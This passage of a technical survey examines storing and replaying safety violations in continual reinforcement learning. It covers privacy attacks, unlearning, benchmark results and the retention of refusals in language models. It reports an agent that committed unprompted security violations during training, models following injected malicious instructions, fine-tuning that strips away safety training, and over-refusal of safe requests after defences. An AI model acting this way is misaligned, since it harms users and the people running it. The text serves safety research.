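A fixed rule can also calculate the cost from the generated state. *SafeDreamer* does this in its world model for tasks with low-dimensional observations, and can therefore set the cost limit for planning to zero. When it uses a learned cost model, it sets the limit above zero because that model may be wrong. A rule such as "the robot is below the top stair" would label generated states correctly, but it wouldn't show whether the robot could reach those states in reality.

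World models that generate long sequences step by step also accumulate errors, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Chen and colleagues avoid this by generating entire trajectories at once, while Wang and colleagues generate single transitions. A single transition leaves less room for error, but training the critic also requires the steps leading up to the hazard. Short sequences that start from recorded states near the stairs might be a reasonable compromise.

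Generated failures are less risky in testing than in training. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses diffusion models to produce rare failure scenarios for automated vehicles. Engineers can inspect these scenarios and discard any that are impossible. When an agent replays generated scenarios during training, an impossible one changes the network's weights before anyone has looked at it.

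### When generation is worth the trouble

Variety is a better reason to generate hazards than saving memory, since recorded falls take up little space compared with an ordinary replay buffer. A generator trained on a hazard buffer of 50 real falls could vary the lighting, the speed and the angle of approach, while the real falls keep it from forgetting. But 50 examples may be too few for the generator to learn what can vary, in which case it will either copy them or invent impossible ones. Copying would also weaken the argument that generators protect private data.

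Sometimes the original data aren't available. Fine-tuning a language model on mathematics, for example, can damage its earlier safety training, and developers rarely publish the data from that training. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) uses the model itself to generate safety examples and mixes them into the fine-tuning data. These examples can only draw on what the model has retained, so they should be generated before fine-tuning begins. The same applies to the robot. If the office owner won't let the recordings leave the building, the generator should produce its falls while it can still train on the real ones, and someone should check the generated falls before the robot starts work in the warehouse.

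## Privacy costs of keeping violations

The office owner who won't let recordings leave the building may have good reason, because a recording of a fall can also show the person the robot landed on. The argument that keeping violations harms privacy has four premises:

1. A model is most likely to memorize rare records.
2. A hazard buffer replays rare records far more often than ordinary ones.
3. Repetition makes a record easier to detect in the trained model, or to extract from it.
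4. The records show people involved in accidents or misuse, so those people bear the risk.

The second premise follows from arithmetic, but the others need evidence. When 50 falls fill a quarter of each batch, each fall is replayed 250 times as often as it would be otherwise.

### Why a rare fall has to be memorized

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorization by what happens when one example is missing. For a training procedure $A$ and a dataset $S$, the memorization score of an example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$ is

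$$\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $h$ is the trained model and $S\setminus i$ is the dataset without that example. Suppose the robot has fallen down the office stairs 5,000 times and off a loading ramp once. If a designer removes one staircase fall and retrains, the critic still predicts a high cost at the stairs, so that fall scores close to 0. If the designer removes the ramp fall, the critic may predict no cost at the ramp, and the score is close to 1.

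Feldman argues that accurate learning requires this kind of memorization when data contain many small groups. Some examples that appear only once are outliers, while others belong to groups that will turn up again. One example isn't enough to tell which is which, so the algorithm has to fit them all. In his illustration, 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 groups whose frequencies are inversely proportional to their rank. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group, and an algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary.

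That is a theorem about a simplified classification problem, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. Memorizing a label is also different from storing a picture. A critic that has learned to assign a cost of 1 to a particular ramp edge has memorized the fall in Feldman's sense, even if its weights retain nothing about the injured person.

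Networks also forget memorized examples quickly. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, trained image classifiers on ten tasks in sequence and tracked the examples with high memorization scores. With a replay buffer of 500 images, accuracy on these examples dropped sharply after two further tasks. With access to all past data, it declined slowly but stayed high. They computed the scores from non-sequential training and warn that the scores may not match what a network memorizes when it learns tasks in sequence. Still, the result suggests that replaying a rare hazard so that the network remembers it also preserves the privacy risk.

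### What repetition does

The best evidence on repetition comes from language models. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) measured how much training text an attacker could extract, for passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times in the training data. Each tenfold increase in copies raised the extractable share by roughly the same amount. Removing duplicates helps, but how much is disputed. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a model that produced memorized text ten times less often after deduplication. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) found only a slight reduction in another family of models, which it attributes to overly coarse deduplication.

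*Hubble* (2025) inserted passages such as biographies into the training data of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. How well a model memorized a passage depended on how often the passage appeared relative to the size of the corpus, and models could forget sensitive text once it no longer appeared in training. The paper therefore recommends diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus and placing it early in training. Hazard replay instead raises the share of sensitive records and keeps using them throughout training.

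The definition of forgetting in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) shows the same conflict. A training algorithm has forgotten an example if, $k$ steps after the example's last use, a privacy attack on it succeeds no more often than a chosen rate. When a quarter of each batch is drawn from the same 50 falls, the algorithm reuses each fall at almost every update, so $k$ rarely exceeds 1 or 2.

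A cost critic outputs a single number, so an attacker cannot prompt it for a camera image as they could prompt a language model for text. For critics and policies, the more realistic threat is that an attacker detects whether a record was in the training data.

### Detecting records in trained agents

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a candidate record, such as a recording of a particular accident, tries to find out whether the agent trained on it.

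*Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues, 2021) tests such attacks on three simulated robots that learn to hop, run or walk. The attacker sees only how the finished agent behaves. It trains similar agents on its own data, then trains a classifier to tell from an agent's behaviour whether the agent was trained on a particular recorded sequence of actions (a trajectory). Accuracy exceeded 84% for single trajectories and 97% for groups of trajectories.

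The replay buffer gave little protection, even though it splits trajectories into shuffled transitions. When Gomrokchi and colleagues trained the classifier on shuffled sequences instead of intact ones, its accuracy dropped significantly, so the order of the actions evidently leaves a trace in the policy. However, the classifier may partly be detecting the style of the policy that collected the data, in which case it would also flag trajectories from that policy that the agent never trained on.

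Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a cleaner design and more current systems. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The researchers split sets of robot demonstrations in half, fine-tuned the models on one half, and tried to tell which half a demonstration came from. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random unused one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

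For OpenVLA, an attack that compared the model's action with the recorded one had an average AUC of 0.92 on single steps. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of steps not used in training, it identified 70% of the training steps. For whole trajectories, measuring only how smooth the model's movements were gave an AUC above 0.99. On a second model, π0-fast, the smoothness measure had an average AUC of only about 0.61, but comparing actions over a whole trajectory still reached 0.97.

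Peng and colleagues also show that the leak grows with training. The AUC for single steps rose from 0.50 before fine-tuning to 0.80 after 1,000 updates and 0.91 after 3,000, then stayed at 0.92 to 0.93 until the end. Repetition therefore increases the leak a lot at first and very little later. This weakens the argument against hazard replay when the dataset is small, because every record is repeated many times anyway. In a buffer of a million transitions, where the algorithm draws an ordinary step only a few times, the gap in leakage between falls and ordinary steps could be much wider.

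Neither experiment involved violations or a hazard buffer. A direct test would train two agents on the same records, one with uniform replay and one with a high hazard share, and attack both. The attacker would already need a copy of the record, so a successful attack would confirm that the recording was used, and perhaps that the operator knew of the accident, but wouldn't reveal an event the attacker didn't know about.

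### What generators give away

Generators can reproduce the records they were trained on. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), the standard demonstration, attacked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and smaller models trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) recounts that the attack recovered 1,280 different CIFAR-10 images, but needed a known, searchable training set and several models trained on different parts of it. The attack on Stable Diffusion used the captions of heavily duplicated images. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports a clear correlation between duplication and successful extraction, and describes diffusion models as much less private than older generators such as GANs.

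This is a problem for generative replay because diffusion models also preserve old skills better than other generators. Models without prompts are harder to attack because the attacker can't steer them towards a memorized example. A generator that accepts "a violation follows within the next 25 steps" as a condition is more useful for safety, but the same condition would let an attacker target the accident records directly. No experiment seems to have tried this attack on generated transitions.

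### When nobody is in the data

These risks matter only if the records concern people. The records in Gomrokchi and colleagues' experiment include the joint speeds of simulated robots, so an attacker who correctly infers that a hopper's stumble was in the training set learns nothing about a person. The same is true of the parcel robot's falls in its simulated office, and of most of the experiments that support hazard replay.

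The privacy risk of keeping a violation depends on what was recorded, so it has to be assessed for each sensor. A log of wheel speeds from an empty warehouse is close to harmless, but joint speeds from a powered leg brace show how its wearer walks. Street video from a delivery robot may show faces and number plates, and someone is most likely to be in the picture, hurt or frightened, at the moment of a violation. With a chat assistant, the stored violation may be a user's own words, which an automatic filter may have flagged by mistake. In images, the hazard (such as the edge of the top stair) and the person are often in different places, so a designer can blur or crop out the person before storing them.

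### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what comes out of training. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $E$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a tiny $\delta$, including a record makes any result at most about 10% more likely, so an attacker learns little about that record from the trained network. The guarantee weakens as $\varepsilon$ grows.

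Training a network under this guarantee usually changes each update in two ways. The program first computes each example's gradient, the change that this example alone would make to the weights, and shortens any gradient above a fixed length, a step called clipping. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the clipping length.

Random sampling strengthens the guarantee, because a record that isn't in the batch can't affect the update. If an update has a privacy loss of $\varepsilon$ for the records in its batch, and a record has probability $q$ of being there, its loss is

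$$\varepsilon'=\ln\!\big(1+q\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\big).$$

The table applies this formula to one of the 50 falls in the store of 50,000, with batches of 256 and $\varepsilon=1$.

| Sampling | Chance that a given fall is in the batch | Privacy loss per update |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5% | 0.009 |
| Hazard share of 1% | 5% | 0.08 |
| Hazard share of 25% | 73% | at least 0.8 |

The last figure is a minimum because the same fall often appears more than once in a batch. Privacy loss accumulates over thousands of updates, so a designer who wants a high hazard share has to add much more noise to give the falls the same protection they would have under uniform sampling.

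Clipping and noise also interfere most with learning from rare cases. A fall that the critic has not yet learned produces a much larger gradient than an ordinary step, so clipping shrinks it more. If the noise is about as large as one clipped gradient, it will hide the signal from a single example but not a signal that 100 examples in the batch share. Feldman points out that an algorithm with $\varepsilon$ around 1 can't memorize individual labels, and that the resulting loss of accuracy can fall disproportionately on less frequent groups. He cites private training that reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% without privacy, and 82.7% on house numbers, compared with 92.8%.

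So the protection suppresses the signal that the hazard buffer is meant to preserve. How much is lost depends on how many independent records show the same hazard. With 5,000 falls down the office stairs, the critic can learn that the stairs are dangerous without depending on any one fall. But it can't learn about the ramp from a single fall, because a guarantee that hides this fall from an attacker also keeps it from influencing the policy.

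The guarantee also has to apply to each person rather than each transition. If the buffer stores each fall with the nine steps before it, the same bystander may appear in all ten transitions, and a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ per transition then weakens to $10\varepsilon$ for that person. Peng and colleagues got much higher scores on whole trajectories, which suggests that this difference is real.

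*Leaky Students* (2026) attacks language models that learn from another model's feedback on their own answers. Differentially private fine-tuning reduced the attack to near chance, but the models gained less from training. Peng and colleagues tried simpler defences that have no formal guarantee. Switching off random parts of OpenVLA while it ran lowered the attack's AUC to 0.72 and reduced task success from around 70% to 67%. Task success fell sharply when they added noise to the actions or rounded them, presumably because a robot needs precise movements.

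### Storage limits and erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organizations to keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires, and gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions. The first rule is hard to apply to a hazard buffer because the buffer's purpose lasts as long as the agent keeps training, so an operator could keep claiming to need the recordings.

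It is less settled whether erasure must extend to the trained network. In *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026) interpret privacy law as requiring the removal of both a record and its effect on the model. In *TrajDeleter*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2024) say it is uncertain whether approximate methods of removing that effect would satisfy the law.

A trajectory can keep influencing an agent after it is deleted from the dataset. Gong and colleagues trained agents on fixed datasets for three simulated robots, deleted 1% or 5% of the trajectories, and continued training on the rest for 10,000 steps, or 1% of the original training. They used an auditing tool to check which trajectories still influenced the agent. On the hopping robot, the tool detected 74% of the deleted trajectories and 80% of those that had stayed in the dataset, so the deletion had made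 almost no difference. On the other two robots, it detected about half and 60% of the deleted trajectories. Longer training would presumably have removed more of their influence. When they retrained the agents from scratch without the deleted data, the tool flagged less than 3% of the deleted trajectories on average.

### Unlearning a fall

Retraining from scratch without the deleted trajectories removes their influence, but it took Gong and colleagues more than three hours per agent even on these small tasks. Their method, TrajDeleter, takes about 1.5% of that time. It trains the policy to minimize reward in the states of the deleted trajectories and maximize it elsewhere, then adjusts the value function to bring it closer to the original on the remaining data. Afterwards, the tool detected between 0.5% and 9.5% of the deleted trajectories, and the agents' returns were within about 2% of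 those of retrained agents.

Treating poor performance on a trajectory as a sign that the agent has forgotten it could be dangerous for a hazard buffer. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023) also rests on this idea. If someone who was on the stairs asks the office to erase the record of a robot's fall, the states to forget are the last metres before the top stair. If the reward includes a penalty for falling, driving on earns the least reward there, so the method would push the robot towards repeating the accident. This risk is inferred from the method, and Gong and colleagues used data from competent agents, where a worse gait in a few states hardly matters. A designer could instead adjust the critic towards what a model trained without that record would predict, but checking the result would require such a model.

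*Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) also uses penalized rewards to make language-model agents forget poisoned or outdated sequences of actions. The penalty suits a safety designer who wants to stop the behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who wants their data removed, because the agent has to train on the record again to learn to avoid it.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora require exact unlearning, meaning that the results after a deletion must have the same distribution as if a neutral dummy record had taken the deleted user's place from the start. This is stricter than differential privacy, which only requires the distributions to be similar. Their algorithm keeps noisy running totals to reduce the computation needed for deletion. Leaving constants aside, the expected computation is a fraction $\rho\sqrt{\ln T}$ of that for retraining, where $T$ is the number of episodes and $\rho$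 limits how much one user can change the outcome. With a million episodes and $\rho=0.01$, that is about 4%. But one term in the bound on lost reward grows as $1/\rho$, so lowering $\rho$ to cut this computation tenfold makes that term ten times larger. The guarantee covers only tabular agents, and no comparable one exists for a cost critic that takes camera images as input.

Even perfect unlearning can make an agent less safe. If an operator deletes the only record of a fall from a ramp, the agent must by definition behave as if nobody had ever fallen off the ramp. Deleting one of 5,000 records of staircase falls has no noticeable effect. An operator can prepare by counting how many people's records cover each type of hazard, and collecting substitute records for any type that depends on one person.

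### Substitutes for the recordings

A designer can keep features, the numbers a network computes from an image, and discard the image itself. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) lists three versions of this method, called feature replay: storing typical examples, storing summary statistics, or training a generator of features. Features take less space than images and don't show a face to anyone who opens the file. But they aren't automatically anonymous, because features detailed enough to distinguish a fall from a near miss may also distinguish one person from another. Stored features also become outdated as the network that computes them changes during training, unless the designer freezes it.

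A designer could delete all the recordings and keep only a frozen danger classifier or risk critic, as Recovery RL and SQRL can do after pretraining. This removes the risk of a stolen archive but not the risk of membership inference, which targets the trained network. Passing the knowledge on to a second network may not help either, since the models in *Leaky Students* leaked membership even though they never received the reference answers as input. Deleting everything also makes later erasure requests harder to meet, because retraining without one person's data requires everyone else's, and TrajDeleter also needs the trajectory being erased.

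Synthetic hazards protect privacy best when there are many real ones to learn from. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) replaces an old task's data with a statistical summary and generates replay from that. With 600 samples, adding enough noise to guarantee $\varepsilon=8$ barely altered the summary, and a membership attack did no better than chance. However, $\varepsilon=8$ is a weak guarantee, because it allows changing one sample to make a result almost 3,000 times as likely. One sample can change the summary by at most $2/n$, so with 50 falls instead of 600, the same guarantee needs 12 times as much noise. The paper concludes that certified privacy and usefulness are incompatible for small $n$, and that private generated replay works only for tasks with plenty of data, which rare hazards lack.

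An expiry date is the simplest measure and the easiest to explain to the people in the recordings. Once replay of a fall stops, the network can begin to forget it, which helps privacy but harms safety. The results of Kozal and colleagues suggest that the network would forget unusual falls first. The operator should therefore replace a recording before it expires. As in Recovery RL, the operator could cause violations on purpose, by rebuilding the ramp in a simulator or sending the robot over the real edge onto a mat, with nobody nearby. A staged fall has the same cost of 1 and the same approach to the edge, and the operator can keep the recording for as long as the ramp exists.

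## What tests across task sequences have shown

To test whether a store of past violations (a hazard buffer) keeps an agent safe, researchers have to return the agent to an earlier task and count its violations there. Few have counted violations this way, and nobody seems to have done it for an agent with a hazard buffer. The closest experiments test ordinary replay on simulated robots and stored refusals on language models.

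### Retained safety and retained reward

Let $C_{\text{end}}$ be an agent's average cost per episode at the end of its training on a task. Let $C_{\text{return}}$ be its average cost when it comes back after training on other tasks, before it learns anything new. With $R$ for reward, the losses of safety and of reward are

$$\Delta_C=C_{\text{return}}-C_{\text{end}},\qquad \Delta_R=R_{\text{end}}-R_{\text{return}}.$$

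An agent has retained its safety if $\Delta_C$ is close to zero, but $\Delta_R$ does not measure safety. Suppose the parcel robot takes the long way round before it leaves the office, but takes the original shortcut when it returns. The shortcut saves time worth 2 units of reward per delivery and causes a fall in 5% of deliveries. Then $\Delta_C=0.05$, while $\Delta_R=-2$ counts as an improvement. Both measures are necessary, because a robot that has forgotten how to deliver anything and stands in the lobby has a perfect $\Delta_C$ but a large $\Delta_R$.

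Coursey and colleagues (2026) measure forgetting as $\Delta_R$, averaged over 20 episodes. For safety, they report total cost, which is the cost summed over all training on a task, divided by the number of visits. This measure combines violations from the first attempt at a task with violations on later returns. An agent that commits many violations at first and then remembers everything can have a higher total than one that commits a few on every visit.

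### Three benchmarks

The study uses three simulated benchmarks and runs each algorithm with five random seeds. In the first, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah earns reward for speed and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds 3.21 metres per second. Its body changes every million steps, in the order intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact. The second follows the same pattern with a four-legged robot, the Ant, which loses two legs at a time and has a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second. In the third, Safe Continual World, a robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence, with two million steps per task. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost is its tilt in degrees.

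The damaged HalfCheetah, like the parcel robot in the warehouse, has little opportunity to break the rule. PPO, which ignores cost, had a total cost of 20,007 with both legs, 903 without the front leg and 1,196 without the back leg. The cost when the agent returns to the intact body would therefore be a natural measure of how well it has retained safe behavior.

The table shows the main HalfCheetah results, averaged over the three versions of the body. Coursey and colleagues designed Safe EWC, which adds elastic weight consolidation to PPO and subtracts five times the cost from the reward. The last column is calculated from the paper's results for each version.

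| Method | Final reward | Total cost (standard deviation) | Normalized forgetting | Forgetting as share of final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,078.8 | 7,368.4 (2,759.2) | 0.242 | 32% |
| CPO | 1,536.3 | 495.5 (109.6) | 0.588 | 84% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,553.5 | 830.6 (453.3) | 0.284 | 40% |
| PPO with replay | 504.9 | 666.7 (1,181.9) | 0.173 | 40% |
| Safe EWC | 1,631.3 | 393.1 (452.4) | 0.180 | 25% |

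The totals are useful only for comparison. By the end of training, the intact runner trained with PPO averaged at least 3.9 metres per second, so it must have broken the speed limit on hundreds of thousands of steps. The total of 20,007 is far too low to be a count of those steps and is probably a sum of logged averages.

### A replay agent that barely runs

Replay has the lowest normalized forgetting in the table and less than a tenth of PPO's cost, but it earns only about a quarter of PPO's reward. Its cost is low because the robot runs too slowly to break the speed limit, an explanation Coursey and colleagues also give. With both legs, the replay agent earned 883 per episode. The reward per step is the speed minus an energy penalty of at most 0.6, so over a standard episode of 1,000 steps the robot averaged between 0.9 and 1.5 metres per second, less than half the limit.

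The low forgetting score is also partly due to its formula, which divides the lost reward by the difference between the agent's initial and final reward. The reported figures imply an initial reward of about −650. The replay agent lost about 200 points each time it returned to a task, which is 17% of its total gain but 40% of its final reward. As a share of final reward, it forgot more than plain PPO.

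The cost figure is too noisy to support a conclusion in either direction. It lies between CPO's and PPO-Lagrangian's, and its standard deviation is almost twice the mean. Cost can't be negative, so a spread that wide among five runs means that one run produced most of the cost, including at least 74% of the total on the intact body.

Even with better results, this experiment wouldn't have tested hazard replay. The buffer held the past 5 million experiences without protecting violations from deletion or sampling them more often. The agent's objective also contained no cost, so replaying an illegal sprint would teach an agent rewarded for speed to sprint.

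The choice of algorithm probably caused the poor reward. Half of the data in each update was old, and on-policy methods like PPO are poorly suited to old data. Coursey and colleagues chose PPO to give every method in the comparison a similar basis, and they recommend trying replay with off-policy algorithms. They reused the settings they had tuned for PPO without replay. They also left out CLEAR's cloning losses, so the experiment doesn't test whether cloning brings old mistakes back.

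### Why did the Ant run out of memory?

In the Ant and Safe Continual World tests, replay ran out of memory. Coursey and colleagues attribute this to the larger state spaces. They consider it a limitation of replay in realistic environments and another reason to prefer methods that store no data.

The arithmetic doesn't support this. An Ant transition takes up 880 bytes, so 5 million of them need 4.4 GB. Even the whole sequence of 8 million steps needs only about 7 GB of the computer's 256 GB. A Safe Continual World state has 53 numbers, compared with 105 for the Ant, and its buffer would need about 2.2 GB.

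The paper doesn't explain the gap. The program may have kept many copies of the buffer. In their 2025 study, Coursey and colleagues ran five seeds at once with ten parallel threads each. If the later study did the same and every thread had its own buffer, the Ant would have needed 220 GB. This is a guess, but some fault of this kind is more likely than a basic limit on replay. Memory would be a constraint with camera images, where a million transitions can take 56 GB.

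### Violations when the task changes

In the 2026 study, CPO's cost jumped when the robot arm first switched from the tap task to the button task, although the rule about the mug had not changed. It jumped again when the button task returned. Safe EWC had no such jumps. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO catastrophically forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes.

The first jump is weak evidence for this. The arm had never pushed a button with a mug in the way, so it may have forgotten nothing and just failed to apply its caution to new movements. The jump on the return is much better evidence, because the arm had already learned to push the button. It is also the only result here that comes close to measuring $\Delta_C$, but the paper shows it as a cost curve and doesn't give a number for the size of the loss.

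A method can do badly when the task switches but well over the task as a whole. On the button task, CPO's average total cost was 8,388, compared with 42,172 for Safe EWC, and CPO completed the task every time, compared with 39% of the time for Safe EWC. Results varied widely between runs for both methods. Still, CPO seems to have had the better overall record on that task despite its visible lapse in safety, which is a good reason to report the cost on return separately.

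The 2025 study examined repeated visits to the same tasks on HalfCheetah. With the intact body, Safe EWC at first broke the speed limit more often than CPO, but less often by the fourth visit. Coursey and colleagues suggest that Safe EWC may help the agent remember the constraint. With the damaged bodies, they attribute the few violations to poor performance, which is the same confound as with replay.

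### Comparing costs at equal reward

On the Ant, four methods happened to earn almost the same reward, which makes their costs easier to compare.

| Method | Final reward | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2,708.7 | 886.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,676.4 | 1,009.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with a PID controller | 2,688.8 | 800.6 |
| Safe EWC | 2,689.9 | 312.4 |

Safe EWC had 61% less cost than the next best method, so standing still can't explain its result, but it isn't clear that memory does either. The other three methods had a cost limit of 25 per episode and no incentive to go below it, whereas Safe EWC loses reward for every violation. Its penalty also stays fixed, while a Lagrange multiplier drops whenever a task has no opportunities to break the rule. An agent with the same penalty and no weight consolidation might do just as well, but Coursey and colleagues didn't test one. The penalty seems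 to have been too severe in Safe Continual World, where Safe EWC completed 14% of the tasks and CPO completed 85%.

CF-EWC, a variant of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), takes the opposite approach to hazard replay. It gives less protection to weights that mattered on costly steps, so that the network can overwrite its unsafe habits. Its total costs were about the same as those of ordinary EWC (6,294 versus 6,423 on HalfCheetah and 11,209 versus 11,062 on the Ant), so making unsafe behaviour easier to forget evidently didn't teach the agent to avoid it. Coursey and colleagues conclude that future methods should retain safety knowledge explicitly, and they propose rehearsing safety-critical states to do this.

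### Stored refusals in language models

The evidence that replay can preserve safe behaviour is stronger for language models. Customers who fine-tune a model on their own data can undo its safety training, even if the data is harmless. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat this as forgetting between two tasks and compare several remedies from continual learning.

Researchers first trained LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems, film reviews or computer code. In a harder version, a tenth of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. They measured safety by the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful test requests that get an unsafe answer.

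The method they recommend is Dark Experience Replay (DER). Before the customer's data arrive, the program stores a few hundred harmful requests $x$, each with its refusal and with the scores $z$ that the safe model gives to every possible next word. These scores are called logits, and the model converts them into probabilities. During fine-tuning, the model $f_\theta$ learns the new task while staying close to the stored scores:

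$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{user}}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim B}\,\big\|f_\theta(x)-z\big\|^2$$

Here $D_{\text{user}}$ is the customer's data, CE is cross-entropy (the standard loss for predicting text), and $B$ is the store. The weight $\lambda$ is a fixed number, not a Lagrange multiplier. The scores contain more information than the refusal alone because they also show how likely every other wording was under the safe model.

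The table gives attack success rates as percentages. Alssum and colleagues tested two other models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, only on mathematics, apparently with the same share of harmful data.

| Model and new task | Customer's data | Ordinary fine-tuning | DER | Lowest rate among other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, mathematics | Harmless | 66.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 (Lisa) |
| LLaMA2, film reviews | Harmless | 6.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 (Refresh Learning) |
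| LLaMA2, code | Harmless | 46.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 (Refresh Learning) |
| LLaMA2, mathematics | 10% harmful | 76.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 (Lisa) |
| LLaMA2, film reviews | 10% harmful | 78.3 | 5.9 | 2.1 (Learning without Forgetting) |
| LLaMA2, code | 10% harmful | 86.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 (Lisa) |
| Mistral, mathematics | 10% harmful | 83.7 | 7.1 | 12.5 (Learning without Forgetting) |
| Gemma, mathematics | 10% harmful | 78.8 | 4.0 | 0.6 (Lisa) |

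DER has the lowest rate in only one of the eight rows. The argument for using it is that its rate was always close to the lowest and it reduced performance only slightly. On Gemma, for example, Lisa (an earlier defence that also uses safety examples during fine-tuning) was safer than DER, but the model solved 21.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 32.6% with DER. Refresh Learning, which replays stored refusals with an extra unlearning step, lowered accuracy on film reviews from 95.4% to 87.3%.

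Learning without Forgetting keeps the model's internal representation of the customer's data close to that of the safe model, without storing any safety data. Its attack success rates on LLaMA2 are identical for harmless and partly harmful data on all three tasks, which may be a copying error in the paper. When a fifth of the mathematics data was harmful, the attack success rate was 55.6% for Learning without Forgetting and 3.5% for DER. Elastic weight consolidation also did poorly, with a rate of 44.8% on harmless mathematics data. These results favour storing examples over protecting weights or representations.

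Matching the stored scores also seems to improve on plain replay. SafeInstr, which only mixes safety examples into the customer's data, had rates of 5.8%, 6.4% and 7.2% on the three partly harmful datasets, compared with 2.3%, 5.9% and 1.7% for DER.

A small store was enough for DER, whose rate on partly harmful mathematics data was 2.3% with 250 stored requests and 3.5% with 50. However, training with DER on partly harmful data made the model overcautious. It refused between 9% and 16% of safe requests that resemble harmful ones, while an ordinarily fine-tuned model refused about 1%. Alssum and colleagues suspect that the additional safety data caused this. The contents of the store may also matter, since it held only harmful requests, while the original safety training had included harmless look-alikes. An obvious next test is to store some of the look-alikes too, just as the parcel robot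 needs to keep examples of ordinary office driving as well as falls.

### Why refusals are not violations

These experiments use supervised training on harmful requests paired with good answers, and the store contains no examples of the model doing something harmful. For the parcel robot, the equivalent would be a store of approaches to the top stair in which it always braked.

DER copies old outputs, much as CLEAR does, but the outputs come from a model that had finished its safety training. Copying them therefore preserves good behaviour and avoids the problem of cloning a violation. The problem would return if that model tended to comply with some of the stored requests.

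The supply of examples also differs, because developers collect harmful requests in advance and the requests don't become rarer as the model improves. The sequence contains only one change of task, so none of the remedies has to keep stored examples useful through several later tasks. But the test is better designed than the robot experiments in one respect, because it measures safety after the new training has ended, so the model can't relearn its refusals during the test.

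### Agents that use tools

Language models increasingly act through tools, running code or sending messages, and reinforcement learning on such tasks can itself cause violations. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training an agent called ROME, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The violations recurred irregularly over several runs while the agent was calling tools and executing code, although it had not been prompted to commit them.

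No published experiment seems to have stored such unsafe trajectories, replayed them while the agent learned other tasks, and checked whether it stayed safe, though a recent one could easily have been missed. One obstacle is that much of this training is on-policy. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains its agent with GRPO, which compares a few fresh attempts at each prompt and has no critic. *RUBAS* (2026) also trains online, and scores whole trajectories on the safety of tool use, arguments and responses as well as on helpfulness. Better scores help an agent learn from a violation that has just happened, but they don't put violations that no longer occur back into its training.

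The nearest approach comes from Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*. Each round of their method, FATE, works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and automatic checks pick out its failures, which include unsafe actions and needless refusals.
2. The same model sees each failed trajectory with the result of the checks, and proposes several corrected versions.
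3. The program tests the corrections, where possible by resetting the environment and carrying them out. It discards those that are useless, invalid or overcautious, and those that another correction beats on every count.
4. The remaining corrections go into a replay buffer, and the model trains on them before a further stage of reinforcement learning.

Yin and colleagues reject training the model to copy the failures because it would learn the unsafe actions. After two rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed malicious instructions hidden in its data in 54.0% of tests, down from 81.2%, and complied with harmful requests in 12.5%, down from 71.9%. It also completed 39.2% of legitimate tasks under attack, up from 13.2%, so the safety gains did not come from doing fewer tasks.

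This shows that failures are useful for training, but it doesn't test retention, because the agent doesn't train on unrelated tasks between the failures and the test. By the paper's definition, the buffer is also rebuilt each round from the current model's failures, so a mistake the model has stopped making would disappear from it.

*Self-ReSET*, which trains reasoning models without tools, provides some evidence for training on recent failures. Its version of Qwen3 resisted 95.1% of attacks in one set of adversarial prompts, compared with 80.2% for a method that starts from a fixed collection of unsafe reasoning and 82.8% for the same kind of reinforcement learning with no unsafe starting points. But the fixed collection wasn't a record of the model's own earlier mistakes, and the test came straight after training. Recent failures may be best for learning a behaviour but not enough to retain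 it.

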